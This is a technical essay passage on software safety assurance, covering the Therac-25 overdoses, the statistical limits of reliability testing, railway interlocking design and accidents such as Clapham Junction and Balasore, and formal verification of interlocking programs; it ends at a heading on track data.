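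The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, and HSE left it unchanged in 2003. Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, describes an earlier stage of the work, in which HSE inspectors collected reports of accidents and incidents they learned of. These reports were not a random sample, because an inspector might never have heard of a specification error that a relief valve made harmless. Even in a random sample, 15 cases out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 29 to 61 per cent.

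Jones's early table also uses finer categories. Poor specification of what the system should do accounted for more than 10 per cent of causes, and poor safety integrity, such as a lack of back-up or safety devices, for more than 30 per cent. Together they come close to the later 44 per cent. If HSE merged the two, most of its "specification" errors were cases of missing protection rather than wrong logic.

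Later evidence neither confirms nor refutes HSE's 44 per cent. SOE's *Safety first* reports on another HSE study, of around 100 serious incidents, but that study asked who could have prevented them, and found that the company in charge could have prevented 75 per cent. SINTEF's review of Norwegian maintenance records attributed 35 per cent of shared causes to operation, maintenance and modification. This equals HSE's combined figure for changes, operation and maintenance, but the match may be a coincidence, because SINTEF counted failed components, most of which had hurt nobody. The 1995 study covered only 34 incidents, but a good deal of engineering advice rests on it, since IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) still calls it one of the most cited publications on functional safety.

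### An alarm that met its specification

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water main that normally had enough pressure for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff made another supply available. Someone shut off the main by mistake, but the water trapped in the line stayed at its old pressure, so the alarm did not sound even though no water could flow.

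The alarm worked as specified, which was to detect low pressure. Its designers wanted to know whether water was available and assumed that pressure was a reliable sign of it. A second sensor would have measured the same trapped pressure, and even a perfect controller would have produced the same result from that reading. Also checking the position of the isolating valve would have revealed this mistake, but not a blockage further upstream.

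### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 also had the software error that contributed to the deaths at Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that the manufacturer relied on the computer alone for protection in the Therac-25, with no separate circuit to protect the patient from a software error.

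The Therac-20's accident record reflected its software and hardware interlocks together, so judging the software by that record would have overrated it. The software error became lethal in the Therac-25, after the manufacturer removed the hardware interlocks.

In February 1987 the manufacturer told its customers about a set of corrections, including a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It measures the radiation directly, so it doesn't depend on identifying the error.

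Moving a function from software to hardware doesn't make it correct, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an equally complex hardware version may be just as hard to validate. The single-pulse circuit is easier to trust because its task is simple. Later designers have not always kept that simplicity. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

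The case is unusual because it involved coding errors, which Leveson and Turner say are rare in computer-related accidents. They say that most such accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or mishandled conditions. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the public record is incomplete.

### What IEC 61508-3 asks of developers

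Part 3 of IEC 61508 prescribes how to develop software, because a program has no parts whose wear could be used to calculate its failure rate.

The work follows a lifecycle that starts with a written specification of the safety requirements. For the overpressure shutdown, this would say that the controller must cut the current to the solenoid valve when two of the three readings exceed 80 bar, and how quickly it must do so. The developers then design the program's structure, choose languages and tools, and write the code. They test the modules separately, then the assembled program, and then run it on the actual controller. At each stage they verify that the result agrees with the previous one, and at the end they validate the whole against the safety requirements. Anyone who later changes the program has to follow a modification procedure, which matters because HSE traced seven incidents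 to changes after commissioning.

An annex gives guidance on choosing techniques for each stage, such as particular kinds of review, test or notation, with stronger recommendations at higher safety integrity levels. People suitably independent of the developers then carry out a functional safety assessment. The 2025 draft adds a binding annex on how far developers may rely on tools used outside the running system, such as compilers.

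### The objection that the techniques lack evidence

Software developed using the methods for SIL 3 is accepted as part of a safety function that must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Critics object that there is hardly any evidence that the methods achieve such a rate. Jones, writing for the regulator, conceded that little or no meaningful data existed on systematic software failures.

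Littlewood and Strigini show how much evidence the connection would take. Suppose a method has met its reliability target in all of n past projects, that the projects are comparable, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the method. The expected probability that the next project also succeeds is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes in ten projects, the estimated chance that the next program misses its target is one in twelve. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would take 998 successful projects. The paper calls even these figures optimistic, because no two projects are quite alike and nobody has a measure of how similar they are. For most methods, there is also little quantitative evidence that the earlier programs met their targets.

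Defenders of these techniques can reply that the techniques remove known kinds of error, whatever the resulting rate. A review of requirements can turn up an unrecognised hazard, and a restricted language rules out classes of programming mistake. Jones argues from HSE's incidents that if companies had followed basic steps, such as assessing the hazards and checking the design against the safety specification, they would probably have identified many of the causes in a group that made up over 60 per cent. Jones was judging with hindsight, and his own agency had published the steps, but the kinds of error he lists are so elementary that his claim is easy to believe.

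The reply is a good reason to use the techniques, but it doesn't justify the number, because removing some errors from a program doesn't show how often the remaining ones will cause a failure.

### How long a test would have to run

The obvious alternative is to run the finished program and count its failures. Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, worked out how low a failure rate such testing can demonstrate. They considered a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems. The target is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years.

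If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). For 99 per cent confidence, a program that only just misses the target should have no more than a 1 per cent chance of getting through the test:

e^(−λt) = 0.01

t = −ln(0.01) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 525,000 years without a failure. The same calculation gives how much testing is needed to show that a program meets the least strict limit of each SIL. For low-demand functions, the tester counts demands instead of hours.

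| Level | Continuous operation without failure | Demands without failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 53 years | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 530 years | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 5,300 years | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 53,000 years | 46,050 |

Testers can divide the hours among several copies, because every copy runs the same program. But Butler and Finelli say that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. With ten copies, testing for SIL 3 would still take 530 years.

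Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer without prior opinions, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure give an even chance of another thousand without one. An engineer who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must essentially have expected them before it began.

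Fixing errors as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time was almost 12 times as long at the 130th failure as at the 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure was less than four times as long. Rare faults may explain this, since in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours starts again after each repair.

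Separate versions of the program don't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

Some products prove extremely reliable in use. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But such a record takes years of service to establish, and it applies to that version of the software in that environment. Ladkin (2005) concludes that engineers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate.

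The last column of the table is much more encouraging. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very high reliability in a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. In the overpressure example, the pressure takes 20 seconds to rise from normal to dangerous, so a simulator could run 4,603 excursions in about 26 hours. That would support SIL 3 for the program, provided the simulated excursions resemble the real ones in kind and frequency and the tester can tell a right response from a wrong one. The fire-water alarm would have passed any number of tests in which the pressure fell. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification works in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where it does work, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

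### What formal proof adds

A proof covers every combination of inputs in the model rather than a sample. If engineers prove that a program never energises the contactors while a gate is open, the result holds even for a combination in the model that would occur once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe two uses of proof. Engineers can prove that a design has a certain property, for example that an output appears only if two modules agree. They can also prove that each stage of development, down to the final program, is consistent with the specification.

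Proofs can contain mistakes, whether people or software produce them. A mistaken proof gives engineers no information about the failure rate, which could be very low or very high. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. They thought a deeper problem was that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, while the product has to work in the real world. A bridge builder can allow for an imperfect model by adding extra steel, but software has no obvious equivalent. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Railway suppliers have since put proved programs into service.

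Engineers could have correctly proved that the fire-water alarm sounds whenever the measured pressure is low. In Hong Kong, they could have proved that the third computer met its design documents, which didn't mention the conflict zones. Neither proof would have caught the error, because the specification itself was wrong or incomplete.

A proof can still contribute to a numerical claim. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a method for a system with two channels, one complex and one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose tests show that the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor who has studied the proof of the simple channel puts the probability that it contains any fault at one in 100. The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is faulty, so the probability of failure on demand is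 at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The probabilities can be multiplied here, unlike those for two ordinary programs, because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, however difficult the input is. But the one in 100 is the assessor's degree of belief, not a measurement. It also has to include the chance that the specification is wrong, which even a flawless proof doesn't reduce.

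## How railway interlockings work and how they have failed

A railway interlocking lets a signal show "proceed" only when the route is free and the points ahead are locked. Points are the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. The rules for a whole station fit in a table, which makes railways a good place to try formal proof. The inquiries into three well-known failures found that the rules were correct but had been applied to false or missing information.

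### Setting one route

This example uses a small station with an invented layout. A single track leads past signal 1 to points 5, where a train either continues along the main line or turns into a loop, a parallel track where it can wait. Signal 2 controls trains that leave the loop and return to the single track. Points 5 are "normal" when they lead to the main line and "reverse" when they lead to the loop. Detectors show whether a train occupies each of four sections: A before signal 1, P at the points, M on the main line and L in the loop.

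Suppose the signaller wants an arriving train to use the main line.

1. The signaller requests the route, typically by pressing one button for the signal and another for the destination.
2. The interlocking checks that no conflicting route, such as the one out of the loop, is already locked.
3. If the points are reversed, a motor moves them to normal, provided that section P is empty and no other route has locked them. Contacts at the rails then confirm that the points have arrived, and the interlocking locks them.
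4. The interlocking checks that sections P and M are clear.
5. Signal 1 changes from red to green.
6. When the train passes signal 1, the signal returns to red so that no second train can follow. The points stay locked under the train.
7. Once the train has cleared the points, the interlocking releases the route.

The third step relies on detection as well as the motor command, because a stone between the rails can stop the points halfway. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) includes two of these rules among its safety properties: points must not move while a train occupies their section, and the signal must return to red immediately after a train starts to pass it.

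The signaller may also want to cancel a route. If the train is already close to the green signal, its driver can't stop in time, and the points could move just as the train reaches them. Approach locking therefore prevents the signaller from cancelling the route in the normal way once a train occupies section A. In a common arrangement, the signal can still go to red, but the points stay locked for a fixed time, long enough for the train either to stop or to run through.

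### The control table

Engineers record these conditions in a control table, also called an interlocking table. For the invented station, leaving out its far end, it would look like this:

| Route | Points 5 | Sections that must be clear | Conflicting routes | Approach locking applies when the signal is clear and | Route releases when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 to main line | Normal | P, M | The other two | A is occupied | P has been occupied and then cleared, and M is occupied |
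| Signal 1 to loop | Reverse | P, L | The other two | A is occupied | P has been occupied and then cleared, and L is occupied |
| Signal 2 to single track | Reverse | P, A | The other two | L is occupied | P has been occupied and then cleared, and A is occupied |

The last column requires a sequence because a detector can briefly give a false reading. If unlocking depended on section P alone, a brief fault there would look like a passing train, and the points could unlock in front of the real train. *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (2014) gives a more detailed example from Panthong station in Thailand. One route there releases only when five sections are clear, a sixth has been occupied and then cleared, and a seventh is occupied. Panthong's tables also cover flank protection, which keeps vehicles on neighbouring tracks from running into the side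 of a train.

Tables grow quickly with the size of the station. *Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) uses a small example layout with eight routes, which gives 28 pairs that might conflict. A station with 200 routes has 19,900 pairs. The general rules are the same everywhere, but each station needs its own entries. One missing conflict could let two trains collide.

### From levers to computers

In the nineteenth century, signallers moved points and signals with levers connected to them by rods and wires. Sliding metal bars lay beneath the levers. Pulling the lever for signal 1 pushed a bar into a notch on the lever for points 5, so the points lever couldn't move.

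Relays later replaced the bars. The current for a green signal passed through a chain of contacts, one for each condition in the table, much as a robot's contactor current passes through its gate switches. In an electronic interlocking, a computer checks the conditions. India Today NE's *Central Bureau of Investigation to investigate train crash in Odisha* describes such a system as microprocessor equipment that reads inputs from the yard and the control panel and processes them according to a selection table. Inspectors now have to look for a wrong wire or data entry instead of a wrongly cut notch. Many computer interlockings still receive their information through relays in trackside huts.

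### Fail-safe track detection

Railways traditionally detect trains with track circuits. A small current flows along one rail of an insulated section, through the coil of a relay and back along the other rail. While the relay is energised, it indicates "clear". When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the relay drops to "occupied". A broken wire or a dead battery also drops the relay, so an empty section appears occupied.

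Railway engineers call this a right-side failure because it stops trains. A wrong-side failure gives a less restrictive indication than it should, such as "clear" for an occupied section. Rust or crushed leaves can cause one by insulating the wheels from the rails. Current from another source can also cause one if it reaches the relay while a train is on the track.

### Clapham Junction, 1988

Stray current of this kind caused the collision near Clapham Junction in south London in December 1988. Parkinson (1989), then transport secretary, told Parliament that 35 people had died.

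Signal WF138 had shown a proceed aspect while a train was standing in the section it protected. According to the trade publication RailTarget, the inquiry traced the fault to a relay room, where recent resignalling work had left an old wire connected at one end and loose and bare at the other. The loose end touched a terminal of a relay that repeated the state of the track circuit. This fed current to the relay and kept the signal at proceed.

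Ford writes in *A temporary wire left in place was the cause of the August accident* that an overtired and undertrained technician had neither cut off the redundant wire nor wrapped its end in insulating tape. Ford stresses the organisational failings behind this. Hidden (1989) recommends in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* that one named project manager should be responsible for a whole signalling scheme, from the first estimate to completion.

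A test of WF138 could have given the right result if the wire was hanging clear of the terminal at the time. To find the fault, someone had to compare the wires in the room with the drawing.

A similar problem returned in 2017, when two trains collided at London Waterloo during signalling works. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), criticises how Network Rail and some of its contractors managed the competence of staff who designed, tested and commissioned signalling. RAIB saw similarities with Clapham and feared that the industry was forgetting some of the lessons from that accident.

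### The Cambrian line, 2017

Since 2011, the Cambrian Coast line in Wales has used a pilot version of a European system that shows permitted speeds on a screen in the driver's cab. On the morning of 20 October 2017, the screens on four trains did not show the temporary speed restrictions, though nobody was hurt. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reports that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

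The limit existed to give people on the crossing enough warning. At an assumed sighting distance of 250 metres, a train would reach them in 30 seconds at 30 km/h and 11 seconds at 80 km/h.

A signalling computer restarted automatically one evening and did not upload the speed restrictions, according to Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. A display nevertheless showed them as loaded, and Modern Railways reports that the signallers had no indication of anything abnormal. RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) describes how the fault was discovered the next day, when a driver who knew the line told the signaller that the screen in his cab did not reflect the restrictions.

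Losing the signal in a track circuit stops trains, but losing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line let them go faster, because the trains couldn't distinguish missing data from a line with no restrictions. The Hong Kong signalling computer that took over without its conflict-zone data had much the same weakness. A safer design would hold trains to a low speed until it had confirmed that they had received the restrictions. The display would also have to show what the trains had received, rather than what the computer was supposed to send.

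### Balasore, 2023

On 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express approached Bahanaga Bazar station, in the Balasore district of eastern India, with a green signal for the main line. The points were set for the loop line, where a goods train loaded with iron ore was standing. The express hit the goods train, and some of the express's coaches fell across the neighbouring track and struck a third train. The Ministry of Railways' *CRS Report on Balasore Train Tragedy* (2023) put the death toll at 295 that July. BusinessLine's *CBI files chargesheet against 3 rail employees for Balasore train mishap* later reported 296 deaths and 1,200 injured.

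The Commission of Railway Safety (2026), which investigates serious railway accidents in India, attributes the wrong signal to two lapses. Staff had previously altered circuits in a trackside hut, and others made mistakes there while replacing an electric barrier at a level crossing.

A bail order by the High Court of Orissa, Mohapatra (2024), in *Mohammad Amir Khan versus State Of Odisha*, gives more detail, though much of it is lawyers' argument and not a finding of the court. Citing the commissioner's report, defence lawyers said that a cable fault in 2018 had led staff to move the circuit for the "points normal" indication to other terminals without marking the change on the drawing. They argued that the men who replaced the barrier in 2023 unknowingly sent its supply voltage into the points circuit.

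The order also allows a rough timeline:

| Time on 2 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:20 to 16:50 | Staff have permission to disconnect equipment for the barrier work |
| 18:34 | The station master routes the goods train into the loop, with the points reversed |
| About 18:50 | The station master sets the main line for the express, but the points stay reversed |
| About 18:56 | The express enters the loop and hits the goods train |

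One defence lawyer pointed out that four trains had used the main line without trouble after the work, but that is weak evidence that the circuit was sound. If the points were normal when those trains passed, a false "normal" indication would have matched their real position. The error became dangerous once somebody reversed the points.

The Commission of Railway Safety recommended that staff test existing circuits against the drawings before changing them, and that a separate team test the result. It also recommended that the interlocking shut down if it received "normal" and "reverse" indications for the same points at once. This would expose a false "normal" as long as the true "reverse" still arrived. The railways revised the standard circuit in August 2024. They are also testing direct connections between the computer and the trackside equipment, which would remove the relays in between.

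Station staff may also have had a warning. According to Frontline, the commissioner found that signalling staff could have traced the fault if the station master had reported that these points repeatedly behaved oddly.

Investigators charged three signalling employees with culpable homicide not amounting to murder. Mohapatra granted them bail in October 2024, after the trial had begun. In his bail ruling, which didn't decide anyone's guilt, he blamed the "composite negligence" of railway personnel. He called the unrecorded 2018 change serious negligence and criticised the investigators for not properly examining it or the station master's role.

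After Balasore, a member of India's upper house asked how many signal failures in the previous three years could have led to such an accident. The minister replied that there had been signal failures but none of that kind, and gave no count. Frontline, however, reports that the commissioner thought the railways could have prevented the disaster by heeding an earlier fault of the same nature. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless that fault was more than three years old. People can count only the wrong-side failures they recognise, and a false "normal" is hard to notice when it happens to match the real position.

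### Moving trains when the interlocking refuses a route

Right-side failures are much easier to notice, because trains stop. If a track circuit fails and shows "occupied", the signal stays red even when the line is empty. Passengers can't wait on the train until a technician arrives, so railways have procedures, called degraded working, for moving trains without the interlocking's permission.

Staff must first do the interlocking's checks by hand. An Indian rule that Mohapatra quotes requires the station master to supervise the setting of the points in person, have the facing points clamped and padlocked, and make sure the route is clear. The driver then receives written authority to pass the red signal, usually at low speed. Each check depends on a person who may be tired, hurried or unsure of a rule they seldom use.

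On 17 June 2024, after automatic signals had failed, a goods train under such an authority ran into the back of the Kanchanjunga Express in north-eastern India, and ten people died. The Commission of Railway Safety found that the station master had issued form T/A 912, although the failure of all signals called for form T/D 912, and that staff hadn't issued the required caution order. The goods train's driver and train manager had no walkie-talkies, and drivers and station masters had received too little instruction in the rules. Tripathi (2024), in *Safety report calls Kanchanjunga Express crash an 'accident in waiting'*, reports that the commissioner blamed systemic failures as well as the wrong form.

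A fail-safe system that often fails can therefore add to the danger. Suppose the chance of a collision is one in 100 million per train while the interlocking works and one in 100,000 under written authority (both figures are invented). If one train in 1,000 runs under written authority, those trains account for about half of all collisions. An interlocking that prevented every collision while it worked would still leave that half, unless it also broke down less often. The commissioner's first recommendation after the Kanchanjunga collision was to make the signals more reliable.

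Another recommendation was to speed up the installation of Kavach, an Indian automatic train protection system. An interlocking controls the signal, but without such a system only the driver can stop the train when the signal is at danger. The Commission of Railway Safety counted 208 cases in five years in which trains passed a signal at danger, and 12 of them ended in a collision.

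## Formal verification of railway interlockings

A large station has too many combinations of signals, points and trains to test, so railway companies use software to prove that an interlocking program obeys its safety rules whatever inputs it receives. The proof covers only the program's logic, not the wiring that supplies its inputs.

### Turning a program into a question for a solver

An electronic interlocking works in cycles, like a safety PLC. *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, by James, Moller and Roggenbach, describes how Swansea University and Siemens Mobility developed, between 2007 and 2022, a way to verify interlocking programs written in Ladder Logic, a graphical language that resembles a relay circuit diagram.

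The verification tool first translates the program into a transition relation, a formula that connects the values of all variables before a cycle, the inputs during it and the values afterwards. Each line of the program sets one variable and becomes one equation.

Engineers then write each safety property once, as a general rule about signals, points and track sections, such as "two different routes that share a track section are never both set". The tool uses the station's track plan to expand each rule into statements about particular routes and sections.

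Finally, the tool uses a SAT solver to check whether any reachable state breaks a property. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The tool gives the solver a formula stating that the program runs as written and the property fails. If no values make the formula true, the property holds.

Working out which states are reachable is difficult. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of potentially reachable states at around 2²⁰⁰⁰, too many for any tool to list. The tool instead uses induction. It proves that the property holds at start-up, and that if it holds before any cycle, it also holds after that cycle. The property therefore holds after every cycle.

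### Two routes over one set of points

The invented station from the previous section has two routes that use points 5 in opposite directions. Route 1 runs from signal 1 into the loop, and route 2 runs from signal 2 out of it. A much simplified program could control the routes with four variables, all false at start-up. A prime (′) marks a variable's value after the cycle.

lock1′ = (lock1 AND NOT done1) OR (request1 AND NOT lock2)

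lock2′ = (lock2 AND NOT done2) OR (request2 AND NOT lock1′)

green1′ = lock1′ AND ready1

green2′ = lock2′ AND ready2

The inputs are "request" (the signaller asks for the route), "done" (the train has passed) and "ready" (the points are in position and the sections are clear). The proof must show that signals 1 and 2 are never green together.

The property holds at start-up, when both signals are red. But when the tool checks whether one cycle can break it, the solver finds a case in which both routes are locked and both signals are red because a train is on the points. This state satisfies the property, but once the train has moved away and both routes are ready, both signals turn green in the next cycle.

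This is a false alarm, because the program never locks both routes. Induction considers every state that satisfies the property, including states the program can't reach. The remedy is to add an invariant, a further statement that is true in every reachable state. Here, the invariant is that routes 1 and 2 are never both locked.

The invariant needs its own proof. At start-up, neither route is locked. Suppose a later cycle is the first to end with both locked. Route 2 can't have become locked in that cycle, because the second line allows this only if lock1′ is false, so it must have been locked already. But then route 1 can't have become locked in that cycle either, because the first line requires route 2 to be unlocked. So both routes were locked before the cycle, which contradicts the assumption that it was the first to end that way. Since a green signal requires a locked route, the two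 signals can never be green together.

Suppose the programmer leaves out one prime and writes "NOT lock1" in the second line. The program then checks whether route 1 was locked in the previous cycle. If both requests arrive in the same cycle, it locks both routes and may turn both signals green. A tester who pressed the buttons one after the other would never see the error.

Another method, bounded model checking, would find the error immediately. It checks the program from start-up through a fixed number of cycles, so any violation it finds is one the modelled program can produce. If it finds none, violations could still occur in later cycles. The Swansea tool tries induction first and then bounded model checking.

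### The B method and Paris metro line 14

SAT-based tools usually examine an existing program. In the B method, developers start with a mathematical specification and derive the program from it in steps called refinements. Each refinement adds detail, and the developers prove that it does nothing the previous version forbids. The final refinement is close enough to ordinary code for a generator to translate it.

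The first version of a driverless train's specification might say only that the train must stop before the next occupied section. A refinement could say how to find the stopping point, by checking the sections ahead in order until one is occupied. The developers must prove that this search always gives a point that the first version allows, even if the next section is occupied. Engineers call a statement like this a proof obligation.

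ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, describe the method's best-known use, on the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro. The safety software there locates trains, supervises their speed and brakes them automatically. It took more than 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved more than 90 per cent of these automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of 8.1 per cent, or about 2,250. The shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport had a larger model, with 183,000 lines and 43,610 obligations, but only 3.3 per cent needed manual proof.

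In both projects, the developers relied on the proofs instead of unit testing the safety-critical components. They still tested how the components worked together and how the whole system behaved. Siemens later used the method on New York's Canarsie line, and its team concluded that development had cost less overall than with conventional methods.

For Alstom's Urbalis 400 train control system, the B proofs showed that the program matched its specification, but not that the algorithm met the safety goals of the whole system. Engineers built further models in Event-B, an extension of the B method for whole systems. These models connected the trains' actual positions to the protected zones the software calculates.

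### Interlocking verification in industry

ter Beek and colleagues report that the Paris transport operator RATP, the French national railway SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now use automatic verification of interlockings routinely. RATP first tried Prover Technology's tool alongside ordinary testing on metro line 3bis in 2009, then used it on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. SNCF is verifying its newest interlockings, which come from Hitachi and Thales, with a solver from the French company Systerel. That work began in 2023 and was still going on in 2026.

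Iliasov and colleagues developed SafeCap, a tool for the type of computer interlocking most common on British main lines. By 2021 it had verified 26 interlockings. SafeCap also uses induction, but with its own theorem prover instead of a SAT solver. For each of 55 safety properties and each possible state change in the program, it tries to prove that the change preserves the property. The table gives three recent projects, with the number of proofs calculated from the other figures.

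| Interlocking | Routes | Points | State changes | Proofs to attempt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 11,078 | 609,000 | 37 s |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 4,462 | 245,000 | 3 s |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 112,560 | 6.2 million | 265 s |

Interlocking Z has about a third more routes than X but ten times as many state changes. The running time depends more on how engineers wrote the program than on the station's size.

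In trials on six of the interlockings, SafeCap found known errors, some planted by the team, in minutes rather than the weeks that manual checking would take. The violations it reports include errors, false alarms and deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train couple to another. Others can't occur at present because another part of the program prevents them. These are still worth knowing about, because an engineer who later changes that part could make the violation possible without realising it.

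SafeCap's role was advisory in 2021, and engineers still did all the manual checks and tests. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Laibinis and Romanovsky, 2023) describes how the tool changed after use on many commercial projects.

The Swansea tool has verified about ten Siemens interlockings, with up to 12,000 program lines and 75,000 variables. Checking one against about 350 properties takes around two hours. James and colleagues say the tool uncovered mistakes that Siemens considers impossible to detect by testing. But for 35 to 40 per cent of the properties, induction failed and bounded model checking found no violation, so nobody knew whether they held. A student project later tried IC3, an algorithm that builds the missing invariants itself, and settled all the properties in less than a second each.

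Most of these results come from the tools' developers. James and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet made a formal business case for theirs, and planned to compare its costs and benefits with those of ordinary development. Run times also leave out much of the human work. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, reports that Prover's tools, once set up, generated, verified and simulated an interlocking for the Shrewsbury to Crewe line in under 40 minutes. Engineers from Siemens and Prover had first gone through several versions of the safety requirements.

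### Finding the cause of a failed proof

When a proof fails, the solver returns a counterexample that may contain values for thousands or even millions of variables, and an engineer has to find the few relevant to the failure.

Eriksson tested a method for tracing a failed safety property to its cause on his small example layout. He removed the condition in signal 21's program that checked whether track 1 was free. The solver then found a state in which the signal was green while a train stood on track 1. Eriksson's algorithm works back from the failed property through the definitions of its terms. Here it found that the signal was green although the route was unsafe, and that the route was unsafe because track 1 was occupied. It also identified the input that reports this, which the program for signal 21 didn't use.

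The algorithm also produced two explanations that didn't lead to the fault, one of which traced why the signal was green. Eriksson doubts that software could identify the right explanation without understanding what the interlocking is for, since keeping every signal red would also satisfy the property.

### Checking the solver's proof

If a solver wrongly reports a violation, an engineer wastes time, but if it wrongly reports that there is none, a dangerous program could enter service. Proving a modern solver correct is extremely hard because of all its optimisations, and *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) points out that every new version would need a new proof. The alternative is to have the solver write a proof log that a much simpler program checks, so that only the checker needs to be correct.

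Bryant, Setzer and colleagues, in *Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*, built such a checker with Siemens for Z3, a widely used solver. The two-route example shows its main kind of step. To check the claim that the two signals are never green together, the checker assumes that both are green. Signal 1 can be green only if route 1 is locked, and signal 2 only if route 2 is locked, but the invariant rules out both routes being locked. This is a contradiction, so the claim is correct. A long log consists of many small claims like this, each of which the checker can use in later steps. The checker follows the sequence of claims that the solver found, so it does not have to search for one.

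The log for a small passing loop had 34 steps. Bryant and colleagues then tried an industrial interlocking whose program has 12,000 lines. Logs from induction had about 29,000 steps and took just under three minutes to check on average. Logs from bounded model checking had more than 500,000 steps and took nearly eight hours. All 19 logs passed, but a valid log from bounded model checking shows only that no violation occurs within the chosen number of cycles.

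Bryant and colleagues have proved the main part of the checker correct with a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) and generated the working program from that proof. They have also verified a check for the steps that convert formulas into the solver's standard form, but only in a separate prototype that they have not yet integrated. They intend the checker for use at SIL 4 but have not yet obtained certification.

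They also have yet to verify the translation from the interlocking program into the solver's language. If the translator inserted the prime that the programmer had left out, the solver's proof would be valid for the translated program but would not cover the one that actually runs. One safeguard is to translate the program with two independently written translators and compare the results. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in several tools for checking railway data, with a second, independent tool repeating the work of the first. Separate teams may still make the same mistake, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

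Railway software of this kind is the closest working example of accepting a control system based on a checked proof. Engineers check the proof before the system enters service, so the proof can take hours. Once running, the interlocking evaluates its conditions in every cycle without proving anything. Proof-gated actuation would need a proof for each command, and some commands, such as closing the valve in the overpressure example, have to take effect within seconds.

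### One proof for many stations

Most of these proofs apply to a single station, and engineers have to repeat the verification if the railway adds a route. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes an attempt to prove the general program correct before anyone adapts it to a particular station.

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems*, extend this approach to any system whose components take turns under a common scheduler. They prove that a property holds for every configuration that obeys stated constraints, however many signals or routes it contains. Engineers then only need to check the constraints for each new site, not repeat the proof. One constraint might be that any two routes that share a track section list each other as conflicting, so a missing entry would fail the check.

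To keep verification manageable, the tool automatically summarises what each component's code does and proves that the code matches the summary. It then uses the summaries to prove properties of the whole system, though people still have to supply the invariant for that system. Cimatti and colleagues tried this on industrial railway and embedded control systems with tens of thousands of lines of code and summaries.

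### Track data and language models

A correct general program can still cause an accident if its data are wrong. RATP used to write a separate program to check the data for each new line. It now uses OVADO, a tool in which engineers write the rules in the mathematical language of B and can change them without rewriting the software. Siemens tested a similar tool on data containing three deliberate errors, and the tool found a fourth that manual review had missed.

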